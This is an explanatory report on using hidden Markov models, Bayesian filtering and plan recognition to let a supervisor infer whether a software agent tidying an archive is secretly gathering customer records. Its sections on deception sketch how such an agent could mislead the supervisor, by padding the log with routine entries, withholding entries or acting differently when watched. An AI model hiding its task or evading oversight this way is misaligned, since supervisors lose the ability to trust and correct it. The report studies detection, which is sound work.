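# Hidden Markov models of an observer's uncertainty about an agent's hidden task

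## An observer, an agent and a task that may be hidden

A hidden Markov model is a mathematical description of a process that moves through a series of unseen states and, at each step, produces an observation that depends on its current state. Such models date from the late 1960s. Speech recognition became one of their main uses, with the speaker's words as the hidden part and the sound as the observed part. Zhang, Hermanns and Jansen (2005), in *Logic and Model Checking for Hidden Markov Models*, also list character recognition, biological sequence analysis and the modelling of communication channels. The same mathematics applies to a supervisor who has given an agent a task, sees only part of what the agent does, and wants to know whether it is pursuing that task or a different one. The task is the hidden state, and the behaviour the supervisor sees is the observation.

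Suppose a manager assigns a software agent to tidy an office's document archive by merging duplicates, renaming files to one pattern and moving old contracts into storage. This is the assigned task, A. But the agent may instead be gathering customer records for some other purpose, which would be a hidden task, H. The manager, who is the supervisor, sees only a log with one entry per action. Each entry is either routine (r), such as renaming a file in the folder the agent has reached, or unusual (u), such as opening a file in a folder that has nothing to tidy.

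Archives are messy, so even an agent that is only tidying one will sometimes produce an unusual log entry. An agent looking for customer records has to open many of the same folders, so much of its log looks routine too. No single entry shows which task the agent is doing, so the manager has to weigh the entries together. An auditor who reads the same log but did not assign the task has to do the same. Both are observers, and a supervisor, such as the manager, is an observer who also assigned the task.

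### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

The simpler object is the Markov chain, which has no hidden part. It consists of a set of states, an initial distribution π, where π(i) is the probability that the process starts in state i, and transition probabilities T(i, j), where T(i, j) is the probability that the next state is j when the present state is i. The transition probabilities out of any one state add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with weather that is hot, warm or cold. To predict tomorrow you may look at today, and looking at yesterday as well would not help. In symbols, with q₁, q₂ and so on for the successive states:

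P(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁) = P(qₜ | qₜ₋₁)

A hidden Markov model keeps all of this and adds a set of possible observations and, for every state i and observation o, an emission probability P(o | i), the probability of observing o when the state is i. It also adds an assumption called output independence, which is that each observation depends only on the state that produced it.

Jurafsky and Martin borrow their example from the computer scientist Jason Eisner. A climatologist in the year 2799 has lost all weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but has a diary recording how many ice creams its writer ate each day. The writer eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on a hot day, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a cold day. Eating three is therefore evidence of a hot day. Eating two is not evidence of either kind of weather, because it is equally probable on hot and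 cold days. Similarly, a log entry that both tasks produce equally often would not help the manager infer which task the agent has, even if the entry looked odd.

Definitions vary slightly between papers. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016), each state has one fixed observation, and the chain is hidden because several states may share the same one. The archive fits that definition, with no change of substance, if "tidying, with a routine entry" and "tidying, with an unusual entry" count as separate states, and likewise for gathering records.

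Real logs can violate output independence. An agent that has just opened one payroll file is quite likely to open the next one, so unusual entries come in clumps, and an observer who treats every entry in a clump as fresh evidence counts the same information several times. The usual fix is to include more in the hidden state, for instance both the task and the folder the agent is working in. This makes the model larger, so somebody has to supply more probabilities.

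### The archive in numbers

For the archive a small model will do, in which the hidden state is the task and nothing else. Its numbers are invented.

| | Task A (tidying) | Task H (gathering records) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the first entry | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a routine entry (r) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of an unusual entry (u) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Next task, basic version | A for certain | H for certain |
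| Next task, version with a switch | A with 0.98, H with 0.02 | H for certain |

The manager reads the log r, u, u, r, u, which has three unusual entries. Five entries would contain an average of 0.5 unusual ones under A and 2 under H, so she sees more than she would expect under either task.

In the basic version the agent has one task from beginning to end, so the transition probabilities don't matter and all the uncertainty is in the initial distribution. *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (Darwin and Kiefer, 2022) treats the choice between two hypotheses this way, as a choice between two possible starting distributions for one model. In one of its examples, other researchers had recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 51 healthy and 51 diseased people during sleep and fitted a model with five hidden states to each group. The question is which group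 a new recording comes from. Those researchers knew who was ill when they fitted the models. A supervisor rarely has logs from agents known to have been gathering records, so the 0.4 in the table is much less reliable than the 0.1.

The version with a switch covers an agent that starts out tidying but later changes task, perhaps because someone else gives it new instructions. Between one entry and the next, the task changes from A to H with probability 0.02, and it never changes back. Under the Markov assumption, this probability stays the same however long the agent has been tidying, so the average wait for a switch is 50 steps. The fifth entry comes four steps after the first, so before reading any of the log, the manager should put the probability that the agent is still tidying at that entry at 0.95 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.876. The probability of H is then about 0.124, more than double the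 0.05 at the first entry.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, which here is 0.05 for H. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, so for one unusual entry the likelihood of H is 0.4. In ordinary English, the likelihood of H would be the probability that H is true, so a manager might misread the 0.4 in the table as "an unusual entry means a 40 percent chance of H". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows how much these two probabilities can differ. About 8 percent of Americans aged 75 or over in 2000 died that year, while about 57 percent of all Americans who died that year were 75 or over.

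Bayes' rule leads from one quantity to the other, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, which for H at the start is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before × P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | A)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H than under A. For an unusual entry it is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. A single unusual entry therefore raises the odds of H from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. The assigned task is still much more probable, because hidden tasks were rare to begin with. For a routine entry the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, and the probability of H falls from 0.05 to about 0.034.

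In the basic version, output independence lets the manager multiply the emission probabilities along the whole log. The log r, u, u, r, u has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00081 under A and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.02304 under H. Almost any particular log of some length has a small probability, so neither number means much alone. Their ratio matters, and the log is about 28 times as probable under H as under A. If the agent may switch tasks, one product per task is not enough, because the switch could have come at any of several points and the manager has to sum over the possibilities. The filter, a procedure that updates the probabilities after every entry, handles both versions.

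Odds also separate the prior, which observers may disagree about, from the likelihood ratio, which they can share. Suppose the auditor is suspicious and starts with a prior of 0.5 for H. After one unusual entry, his probability is 0.8 and the manager's is 0.17, but both have multiplied their odds by 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that likelihoods are often easier to agree on than priors because people can check them against frequencies. The company could estimate the 0.1 from logs of ordinary tidying, but the 0.4 would be harder to check this way.

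The form used here implicitly assumes that A and H are the only possibilities. If the agent is doing some third thing that produces unusual entries even more often than H does, the calculation will still count those entries as evidence for H.

### Whose uncertainty it is

These probabilities describe the manager's uncertainty, not the agent. In the basic version, the agent has one task or the other from the start, and the 0.05 is the manager's degree of confidence, which is how the Bayesian tradition in philosophy interprets such probabilities. The probabilities she holds after reading some of the log are also degrees of confidence. Together they make up her belief, which is a distribution over the hidden states given all the observations so far. Zhang and colleagues, who use the term "belief state", warn that it "is not really a state of the HMM" and describes only what we know about the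 state. If the auditor has seen a record of network traffic that the manager has not, the two can hold different beliefs about the same agent at the same moment without either having made a mistake.

For the same reason, the model does not describe the agent's mind. Writing "the task is H" means assuming that the agent's behavior follows the pattern that gathering records would produce, with unusual entries four times in ten. A log of r's and u's does not help determine whether anything inside the software represents that goal or the manager.

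### What counts as deception

An agent can have a hidden task without deceiving anyone. In this report, deception means pursuing a task other than the assigned one while causing the supervisor to believe that the agent is pursuing the assigned one. The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* considers this too broad, because it would count as deceivers both a white object that looks red in a certain light and a person who passes on a mistake in good faith. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon's narrower definition requires that the deceiver intentionally cause or sustain the false belief by bringing about the evidence on which the other person holds it. "Causing" should be read in that narrower sense here. For software, "intentionally" can mean simply that the agent selects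 its actions partly for their effect on what the supervisor will believe.

The definition therefore excludes many problems in the archive. An agent that misfiles a hundred contracts while tidying has made an error. So has one that misreads its instructions and tidies the wrong archive, even though the manager may still think the right one is in order. If the logging software malfunctions and drops all entries for the payroll folder, the log looks cleaner than it should, but the agent did not cause this.

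Privacy is harder to classify. Suppose an agent is tidying as told but leaves the contents of personal letters out of the log. The manager doesn't learn what the letters say, but she has no false belief about the agent's task. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count preventing a true belief as a negative kind of deception, while others answer that a person can be uninformed without being mistaken. The working definition follows the second view, so it doesn't count this omission as deception. But if the agent is gathering records and withholds entries so that the manager will go on believing it is tidying, the omission is deception because it sustains a false belief.

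An agent can deceive an observer without stating anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. An agent can likewise deceive with a log in which every line is true, for example by renaming forty files between one customer record and the next so that the log looks dull.

The model in the table covers only the first half of this definition. It has a state for "pursuing another task" but none for "trying to be believed", so the same log gives the same probability whether the agent has H because of a misreading or is covering it up. The emission probabilities are also fixed, whereas an agent that cares what the manager thinks would presumably behave differently when it expects her to look. Deception also requires the supervisor to actually hold the false belief, and the manager has only a probability.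 It is fair to say she believes the agent is tidying when the probability of A is 0.95, but hardly when it is 0.6. She has to choose the threshold on practical grounds, because the model does not provide one.

### Two uses of probabilistic logic

Logic has two uses here that are easy to confuse. The first is as a language for writing down a model. A probabilistic logic program is a set of facts and rules, some of which hold only with a stated probability. The archive needs only a few, such as "if the task is H, the entry is unusual, with probability 0.4". A computer can use them to calculate the probability of a conclusion, such as the probability that the task is H given the log.

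Logic can also be used to state properties of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues designed a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the probability that something happens over time, for hidden Markov models. A typical formula puts a bound on the probability that the model produces a given sequence of observations, and an algorithm checks whether the formula is true. In the basic version of the archive, "the model produces r, u, u, r, u with probability at least 0.02" is true if the agent starts with task H and false if it starts with task A. It is also false at the manager's initial belief, where that log has a probability of about 0.0019. The formula can be checked there because formulas in this logic can apply to beliefs as well as states.

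## Updating the belief about the task step by step

The manager does not have to wait for a complete log before drawing a conclusion. Each time an entry arrives, she can compute her new belief from her previous belief and that entry alone. The filter does this by repeating three steps:

1. Predict. Use the transition probabilities to work out how probable each hidden state is at the next entry.
2. Weight. Multiply each of these probabilities by the emission probability of the entry that has arrived.
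3. Normalise. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, with bₜ(j) for the belief in state j after entry t, and oₜ for the entry itself:

predictedₜ(j) = Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) × T(i, j)

bₜ(j) = P(oₜ | j) × predictedₜ(j) / Σₖ P(oₜ | k) × predictedₜ(k)

At the first entry there is no earlier belief, so the initial distribution π stands in for the predicted values.

With N hidden states, the prediction step takes N² multiplications and the other two steps take roughly N each, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the log. Listing every possible sequence of hidden states would be impractical, since two states and thirty entries already give over a billion sequences. The filter avoids this by adding together the probabilities of all histories that end in the same state. It can do so because, under the Markov assumption, how the agent reached its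 present state does not affect what it does next. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, call the belief a "sufficient statistic" of the observations. If the manager only cares about the present and the future, she could keep the current belief and delete the old entries without losing any information she needs.

### The five entries

The prediction step doesn't change the belief when the task is fixed. In the version with a switch, it moves 2 percent of A's probability to H before each new log entry. The log is r, u, u, r, u.

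| Entry | Belief in H, fixed task | Predicted H, with a switch | Belief in H, with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: r | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 2: u | 0.123 | 0.053 | 0.184 |
| 3: u | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 4: r | 0.272 | 0.510 | 0.409 |
| 5: u | 0.600 | 0.421 | 0.744 |

In the version with a switch, the manager believes H with probability 0.034 before the second entry. Adding 2 percent of the remaining 0.966 gives a predicted probability of 0.053. The entry is unusual, so she multiplies 0.053 by 0.4 and 0.947 by 0.1, which gives 0.0213 for H and 0.0947 for A. These add up to 0.116, so her updated probability of H is 0.0213 / 0.116, or 0.184.

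The total is the probability that the manager gave to an unusual entry just before she saw one. The product of the five totals is the probability of the whole log, about 0.0028 in the version with a switch and 0.0019 in the version with a fixed task. The log is thus about 1.4 times as probable with a switch, which is hardly any evidence for choosing between the two versions.

### Why recent entries count for more

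If the task is fixed, the order of the entries does not affect the final belief. Three unusual entries (u) and two routine ones (r) multiply the odds of H by about 28 in any order, and the belief ends at 0.600. If the task can switch, the order matters, so the log u, u, u, r, r gives a final belief of 0.648, while r, r, u, u, u gives 0.812.

The odds show why. In the version with a switch, each update is

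new odds of H = likelihood ratio of the entry × (old odds of H + 0.02) / 0.98

The 0.02 in the numerator represents the case where the agent has just switched to H. In that case, the agent was still tidying when it produced the earlier entries, so they provide no evidence about its new task. The first entry is therefore evidence only about whether the agent had H from the start, while the latest entry helps test for H no matter when the agent switched.

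This explains only part of the rise from 0.600 to 0.744. Most of the rise comes from the prior, since the probability of H at the fifth entry is already 0.124 before the manager reads anything. With the log's full ratio of 28, the belief would then reach 0.80. It reaches only 0.744 because the early entries count only in part, which lowers the ratio for the whole log to about 21.

The difference is much larger after a long clean record. After twenty routine entries, the manager needs eight unusual entries in a row before H becomes more probable than A if the task is fixed, but only two if it can switch. When the task can switch, the probability of H settles at about 0.041 during the clean record instead of falling towards zero, because the 2 percent that the prediction adds at each step balances what the routine entry takes away.

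Much of the work on this effect comes from research on perception, where the source of a noisy signal can flip back and forth between two alternatives. If h is the probability of a flip at each step, the formula in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) amounts, in terms of odds, to

odds before the next observation = ((1 − h) × odds + h) / (h × odds + 1 − h)

When h is zero, the odds carry over unchanged and no evidence is lost. When h is 0.5, the right-hand side is always 1, so only the latest observation counts. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) shows that for values of h in between, old evidence gradually loses influence and the prediction can never be more certain than 1 − h. If the agent in the archive could also switch back to tidying with probability 0.02, the manager could never begin an entry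 more than 98 percent sure of H.

People can do something close to this without being taught the formula. Glaze, Kable and Gold had 48 people judge which of two triangles on a screen was the source of a star. The source switched at a rate that varied between blocks of trials, and participants weren't told the rate. For 43 of them, a model in which the person adapted to each block's rate fitted the choices better than one that ignored the changes, although the adaptation was imperfect. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, 76.7 percent of participants did better on a similar task than a calculation that weighted all the evidence equally, and 87.8 percent did better than one that used only the last sample. But many of the triangle sessions included periods of feedback about the correct answer, which a supervisor seldom gets about an agent's real task.

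The switching probability is harder to get right. Veliz-Cuba (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, finds that an ideal observer discounts old evidence at a rate set by how often the hidden state changes. According to *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019), an observer who assumes too high a rate discards good evidence and reacts to noise, while one who assumes too low a rate is slow to notice a real change. For the manager's log, switching probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.10 give final beliefs of 0.600, 0.744 and 0.917. An observer can estimate the rate from the same evidence, as *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) describes, but this relies on the state changing many times. If an agent switches at most once, the manager has almost nothing to estimate from and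 would need logs from many agents.

Hidden semi-Markov models do not assume a constant switching rate, so the time spent in a state can follow other distributions. Boussemart (2011), in *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, fitted both ordinary and semi-Markov models to the behavior of people operating unmanned vehicles, in order to alert their supervisor to probable anomalies. The semi-Markov models added useful information about timing for single operators, while the ordinary models handled the complexity of teams better.

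### Looking back over the log

The filter estimates the agent's current state, which helps the manager decide whether to stop it now. If she does stop it, she will want to know which of its earlier actions to check. Smoothing helps with this by revising the belief about a past state using all the later entries. The smoothed odds of H at an entry are the filtered odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the later entries. In the version with a switch, the entries u, r, u that follow the second one are about 8.3 times as probable if the agent already had H at the second entry as if it did not. This raises the belief in H at that entry from 0.184 to 0.651.

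| Entry | Filtered belief in H | Smoothed belief in H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

The standard method, the forward-backward algorithm, runs the filter forwards through the log, then makes a second pass backwards to collect the ratios for the later entries. If the task is fixed, the second pass is unnecessary. The agent has the same task at the first entry as at the fifth, so the smoothed belief is 0.600 at every entry.

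The manager may also want a single account of what happened, for example for an incident report. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of hidden states. It works like the filter, but for each state it keeps only the most probable history leading there, while the filter adds up the probabilities of all the histories. For the manager's log, the most probable sequence is H at all five entries, with probability 0.415. Tidying throughout has probability 0.256, and a switch between the first and second entries has probability 0.236.

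The most probable sequence is H throughout, even though the smoothed belief in H at the first entry is below one half. This is possible because several sequences begin with A, and their probabilities add up to 0.585, but none of them alone is as probable as H throughout. Picking the more probable task at each entry separately would give A, H, H, H, H, which is only the third most probable sequence. The most probable sequence can also change completely after one new entry. After four entries it was tidying throughout, with probability 0.59, but adding the fifth changed the inferred task at every earlier entry. A manager who reports the most probable sequence should also report its probability and the next most probable sequences.

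### Adding the agent's situation to the hidden state

To allow for clumps of unusual entries, the manager can make the hidden state a pair, (task, situation), and run the same filter on the pairs. The belief about the task is then a sum over the situations:

b(task) = Σₛ b(task, s)

Suppose that one folder in eight is messy, and that tidying produces unusual entries with probability 0.45 in a messy folder and 0.05 in a neat one, so the average is still 0.1. Suppose also that an agent gathering records produces them with probability 0.4 in either kind of folder. If the task is fixed and the agent stays in one folder, two unusual entries in a row have the following effect.

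| Task and folder | At the start | After u | After u, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, neat | 0.831 | 0.361 | 0.061 |
| A, messy | 0.119 | 0.465 | 0.705 |
| H, neat | 0.044 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| H, messy | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| H in total | 0.050 | 0.174 | 0.234 |

The first unusual entry moves the belief in H to 0.174, the same as in the smaller model without folders. The second moves it only to 0.234, compared with 0.457 in the smaller model. By then the manager has a better explanation for unusual entries, that the agent is tidying a messy folder, so the second entry has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4. She would miss this if she tracked the task alone, because the weight of the second entry depends on what she learned about the folder from the first.

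The hidden state in Amato and Baisero's model likewise combines the observer's own state, the observed agent's state and the agent's goal. The goal stays constant, as the task does in the basic version of the archive. Combining variables in this way increases the number of hidden states. Two tasks and fifty folders make a hundred pairs, and a prediction that considers every move from one pair to another takes ten thousand multiplications.

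### Tasks made of subtasks

Most tasks have more structure than a pair can conveniently hold. Tidying consists of merging duplicates, renaming files and moving contracts, and each of these consists of single actions. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, represent this structure with a hierarchy of policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each state of the environment. The top policy selects a policy one level down, which selects another below it, and so on down to single actions. When a selected policy reaches one of its possible end states, it stops with a stated probability. Once it stops, the policy above either selects again or stops as well.

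In the archive, a search through folders might serve both A and H and look the same in the log either way. The manager would learn little about the task during the search, and more when it ended and the agent chose what to do next.

The observer's belief now has to cover the current policy at every level, and in general its size grows exponentially with the number of levels. Bui and colleagues get round this with an independence result. If you know which policy is running at some level, and when and in what state it started, the levels above give no further information about the levels below. If the observer knew the agent's states and when each policy ended, the belief would reduce to a simple chain of levels, and each update would take a roughly constant amount of work.

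A real observer knows neither the states nor the ending times, so the algorithm guesses them. It randomly generates many histories of both, weights each history by how well it fits the observations, and computes the beliefs about the policies exactly within each one. In a simulated building with eight rooms and three levels of policies, its error was about a fifth that of a method that guessed everything, with the same number of histories. Each history took about twice as long to process, so the overall gain in efficiency was roughly eightfold.

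Bui and colleagues also tried the method on people walking through a corridor, a laboratory and two offices under six cameras. When one person reached a server, "using the server" and "passing through" were equally probable at first, and "using the server" became more probable as he stayed in the same place. The probability that he would leave by the left entrance stopped changing almost as soon as he entered the laboratory. The model had only one policy for that room, so nothing he did there was evidence about his exit. The examples cover only a few trajectories, and the figures measure the error of the approximation, not how often the system identified someone's intention correctly.

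The model allows only one top-level policy at a time, so it cannot represent an agent that tidies the archive and gathers records along the way. An observer could add "both" as another task, but would then have to specify how the agent divides its time between the two.

### When some of the actions are missing

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, allow an agent to have several goals at once and to hide some of its actions. They start from a plan library, which lists the steps towards each goal and the order in which they must come. At any moment the agent has a pending set of actions that its earlier actions have made possible. When it carries out one of these, that action leaves the set and any actions it has enabled are added. The successive pending sets form a Markov chain, which is hidden because the observer does not see all the actions.

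The observer can use the library to infer actions that nobody saw. In one example, a computer intruder may want to steal information or deface a web page. Stealing information takes five steps: scanning the system, breaking in, gaining full privileges, taking the data and cleaning up the traces. Defacing a web page also starts with a scan and a break-in. Suppose the observer sees the break-in and then finds that someone has deleted the logs. The intruder must have taken at least two hidden actions, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up that deleted the logs.

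If the observer allows for up to three actions, nine histories fit. One contains only the two necessary actions and is compatible with either theft or vandalism. Two add a step that only theft requires, two add a step that only vandalism requires, and the other four contain a second scan, which suggests that the agent has two goals at once. Theft and vandalism are equally probable because the evidence supports them equally. A combination of either one with a third goal, gathering information, is much less probable.

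A gap in the archive log could work the same way. If the log shows the agent renaming a file in a locked folder but doesn't show the agent unlocking the folder, the manager can infer the missing action and ask which task would have called for it.

The method depends on a limit to the number of hidden actions. If the limit is two and one break-in is visible, the intruder can have taken at most three steps, so she cannot yet have reached the theft, which is the fourth. Without a limit, a log with no reported actions would be compatible with almost anything. Geib and Goldman suggest replacing the limit with a probability distribution over the number of hidden actions, and they note that some actions are harder to hide than others. They also assume that every reported action happened in the reported order, though they concede that an observer of hostile agents has to question this. They do not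 claim to have an efficient algorithm.

### Suspicious passengers in a simulated airport

*Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe, 2012) compares several ways of combining weak evidence about a person's purpose. In its simulated airport, one passenger tries to get from one point to another while avoiding security staff. Ordinary passengers also sometimes turn round near an officer, so a single turn is not enough to identify the passenger who is avoiding them.

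The first stage of their system picks out the encounters between a passenger and an officer and scores each one with two coupled hidden Markov models, one trained on ordinary passengers and one on suspicious passengers. A coupled model has a hidden chain for each person, and each person's next state depends on the current states of both. Gamino (2016), in *HMM-Based Techniques for Intent Recognition in a Simulated Realistic Naval Environment*, describes this as a joint model whose states are the pairs of states of the separate models. The second stage combines a passenger's scores into one measure of suspicion and compares it with a threshold.

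For each number of officers, Kaluža and colleagues ran 30 simulations with 100 people, one of them suspicious, and then resampled the data so that suspicious cases made up 20 percent. They compared five ways of doing the second stage:

- Counting flags a passenger who has more than a certain number of suspicious encounters.
- Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the encounters, as the manager does with a fixed task.
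- The hidden Markov detector fits one model to the sequences of ordinary passengers and another to those of suspicious passengers, and compares how well they explain a new sequence.
- Utility-based plan recognition (UPR) adds up the encounters after weighting them by the costs of missing a culprit and of stopping an innocent person.
- F-UPR, the new method, gives a suspicious encounter more weight the more of them came before it, and lets suspicion decay over a run of normal ones.

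The table gives the results with ten officers. Recall is the share of suspicious passengers whom the method flags, precision is the share of flagged passengers who are suspicious, and the F-measure combines the two into a single score. The last column shows how many ordinary passengers the method flags if the threshold is low enough to catch every suspicious one.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F-measure | Ordinary passengers flagged when recall is 1 |
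|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.619 | 0.464 | 0.530 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.857 | 0.581 | 0.693 | 27.0% |
| Hidden Markov models | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.649 | 52.6% |
| UPR | 0.857 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 25.6% |
| F-UPR | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 21.7% |

Counting did worst, and the archive suggests why. A count gives a barely suspicious event the same weight as a blatant one and ignores normal events. Three unusual entries among five favour H by about 28 to 1, but three among thirty favour A by about 900 to 1, because the 27 routine entries all count against H. The count is three in both cases. In an airport, a passenger who happens to meet many officers will collect suspicious encounters simply by being there longer.

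Kaluža and colleagues give another reason: a count adds up events linearly, while a second turn near an officer should weigh more if it follows a first. Bayes' rule alone produces part of this effect. In the basic version of the archive, the first unusual entry raises the belief in H by 9 percentage points and the next by 24, although both have a likelihood ratio of 4. F-UPR, in effect, also makes the ratio itself depend on the history. This is reasonable if a suspicious person's encounters resemble one another in ways that the independence assumption leaves out, and F-UPR's lead over naive Bayes suggests that they did here.

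The hidden Markov detector's poor result is weaker evidence against such models than it may seem, because the detector's input at the second stage was only a label, normal or suspicious, for each encounter, whereas naive Bayes could use the probabilities from the first stage. When Kaluža and colleagues applied ordinary hidden Markov models directly to the passengers' movements, leaving out the officers, precision fell to about 10 percent. A passenger's turns were informative only in relation to someone the passenger might want to avoid.

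They also compared the two best methods, F-UPR and UPR, on simulated drivers, some of whom zigzagged between lanes. F-UPR reached an F-measure of 0.632 after 25 observations and 1.000 after 125, compared with 0.540 and 0.947 for UPR.

The airport figures are not a reliable guide to performance in a real terminal, because the passengers and their nervousness were simulated and the 30 runs included only 30 suspicious people. The precision also depends on the resampling, which made suspicious cases 20 percent of the data. With F-UPR set to catch every suspicious passenger, just over half of the passengers it flagged were suspicious. If suspicious cases made up 1 percent of the data, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4 percent.

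## Predicting how each task would make the agent act

The filter computes a belief from emission probabilities that someone has to supply. Those for the archive are invented, and Kaluža and colleagues trained theirs on simulated passengers whose purposes they had chosen. To get these probabilities for a real agent, the observer can write down the plans that would serve each task, compute what an efficient agent would do with each task, or count what agents with known tasks did in the past. She also needs a list of the tasks the agent might have and a prior for each.

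### Writing down the plans

Geib and Goldman inferred an intruder's goal from a plan library. To make one for the archive, somebody would write out the ways to merge duplicates, rename files and move contracts, and also the ways to gather customer records. If the library gives the probability of each plan, P(action | task) can be calculated from the task's plans that fit the actions so far. It is the total probability of those in which that action comes next, divided by the total probability of them all. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, compare inferring a goal from a plan library to parsing a sentence, where the observed actions are the words and the library is the grammar.

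Library methods are fast and accurate even when some actions go unseen, according to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020), but someone has to encode all the possible plans in advance. An action that fits none of a task's plans has probability zero under that task, so seeing one such action rules the task out permanently. This is a bigger problem for H than for A, because the manager knows how she would tidy an archive but would have to imagine every way of gathering customer records. If the agent reads the records from a backup she has forgotten about, the library rules out the true task.

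Agents can also mix plans. A plan of five steps and a plan of four can be interleaved in 126 ways, and the library has to allow for all of them. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the number of possible plans an observer has to consider often grows exponentially when actions form complex hierarchies.

### Letting a planner find the plans

A planner is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It needs a domain theory, which lists the facts that can be true and gives the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. Moving a contract into storage, for instance, might require an open folder and cost 1. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, use a planner in place of a library. Their earlier method, from 2009, accepted a goal only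 if one of its cheapest plans fitted the observations, so one wasted step could eliminate every candidate. The newer method compares two costs for each goal G, given the observed actions O:

Δ(G, O) = cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits O − cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not

A plan fits if it contains the observed actions in the observed order, possibly with others in between, so the log may have gaps. To get both costs from an ordinary planner, Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the domain theory that becomes true only when the agent has carried out all the observed actions in order. The planner then solves two problems, reaching G with the marker true and reaching G with the marker false.

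They assume that the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate β. The odds that a plan for G fits the observations are then exp(−β × Δ(G, O)). Since the plan either fits or does not, this gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G, O)))

Suppose the archive agent opens the invoice folder, and we measure a plan by its number of actions. An agent gathering customer records can finish in six actions if it uses the invoices, but needs eight if it pieces the records together from letters. An agent that is tidying has nothing to do in that folder, so opening it lengthens its plan from nine actions to ten.

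| | Task H (gathering records) | Task A (tidying) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that opens the folder | 6 | 10 |
| Cheapest plan that does not | 8 | 9 |
| Cost difference | −2 | +1 |
| P(O given the task), with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Posterior with equal priors | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Posterior with the manager's priors | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, and the equal priors are those of the suspicious auditor.

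β measures how closely the agent sticks to efficient plans, and someone has to choose its value. With equal priors, the belief in H would be 0.66 for a β of 0.5 and 0.95 for a β of 3. If β is close to zero, the agent acts almost at random, and its actions carry hardly any information about its task.

The method gives costlier plans a lower probability instead of ruling them out, so it tolerates some inefficiency in the agent's behaviour. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent walks across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six possible goals. Its path is not the shortest way to any of them, so the 2009 method would have rejected all six. After six steps, the cost difference is about 3.2 for one wrong goal and 0.8 for another, which with β = 1 would give likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.30. The most probable goals change along the way, and after eleven steps the true goal is clearly the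 most probable.

The formula is an approximation because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, not the number of plans of each kind. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the cost difference is zero and the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. This could matter in an archive, where an agent can usually do the same job in many orders.

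Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including one they derived from Geib and Goldman's plan library for computer intrusions. When a tenth of the intruder's actions were visible, the true goal always ranked as most probable, though an average of 1.8 of the 15 candidates shared that rank. When half were visible, only the true goal ranked first. In a harder test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and an average of six words tied for first place when a tenth of its actions were visible.

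Each word puzzle required solving 40 planning problems, two for every word, which took an exact planner between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but it ranked the true word first in only 73 percent of cases, even when every action was visible. In four of the six kinds of problem, including these two, the observed agent followed an optimal plan, so most of the results come from agents that fit the efficiency assumption exactly.

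The method also assumes that the effects of actions are certain, that both agent and observer know the starting situation completely, and that the agent doesn't take detours to mislead the observer. An agent that is new to the archive has to look for things, and its search will seem wasteful compared with a plan made with full knowledge of where everything is.

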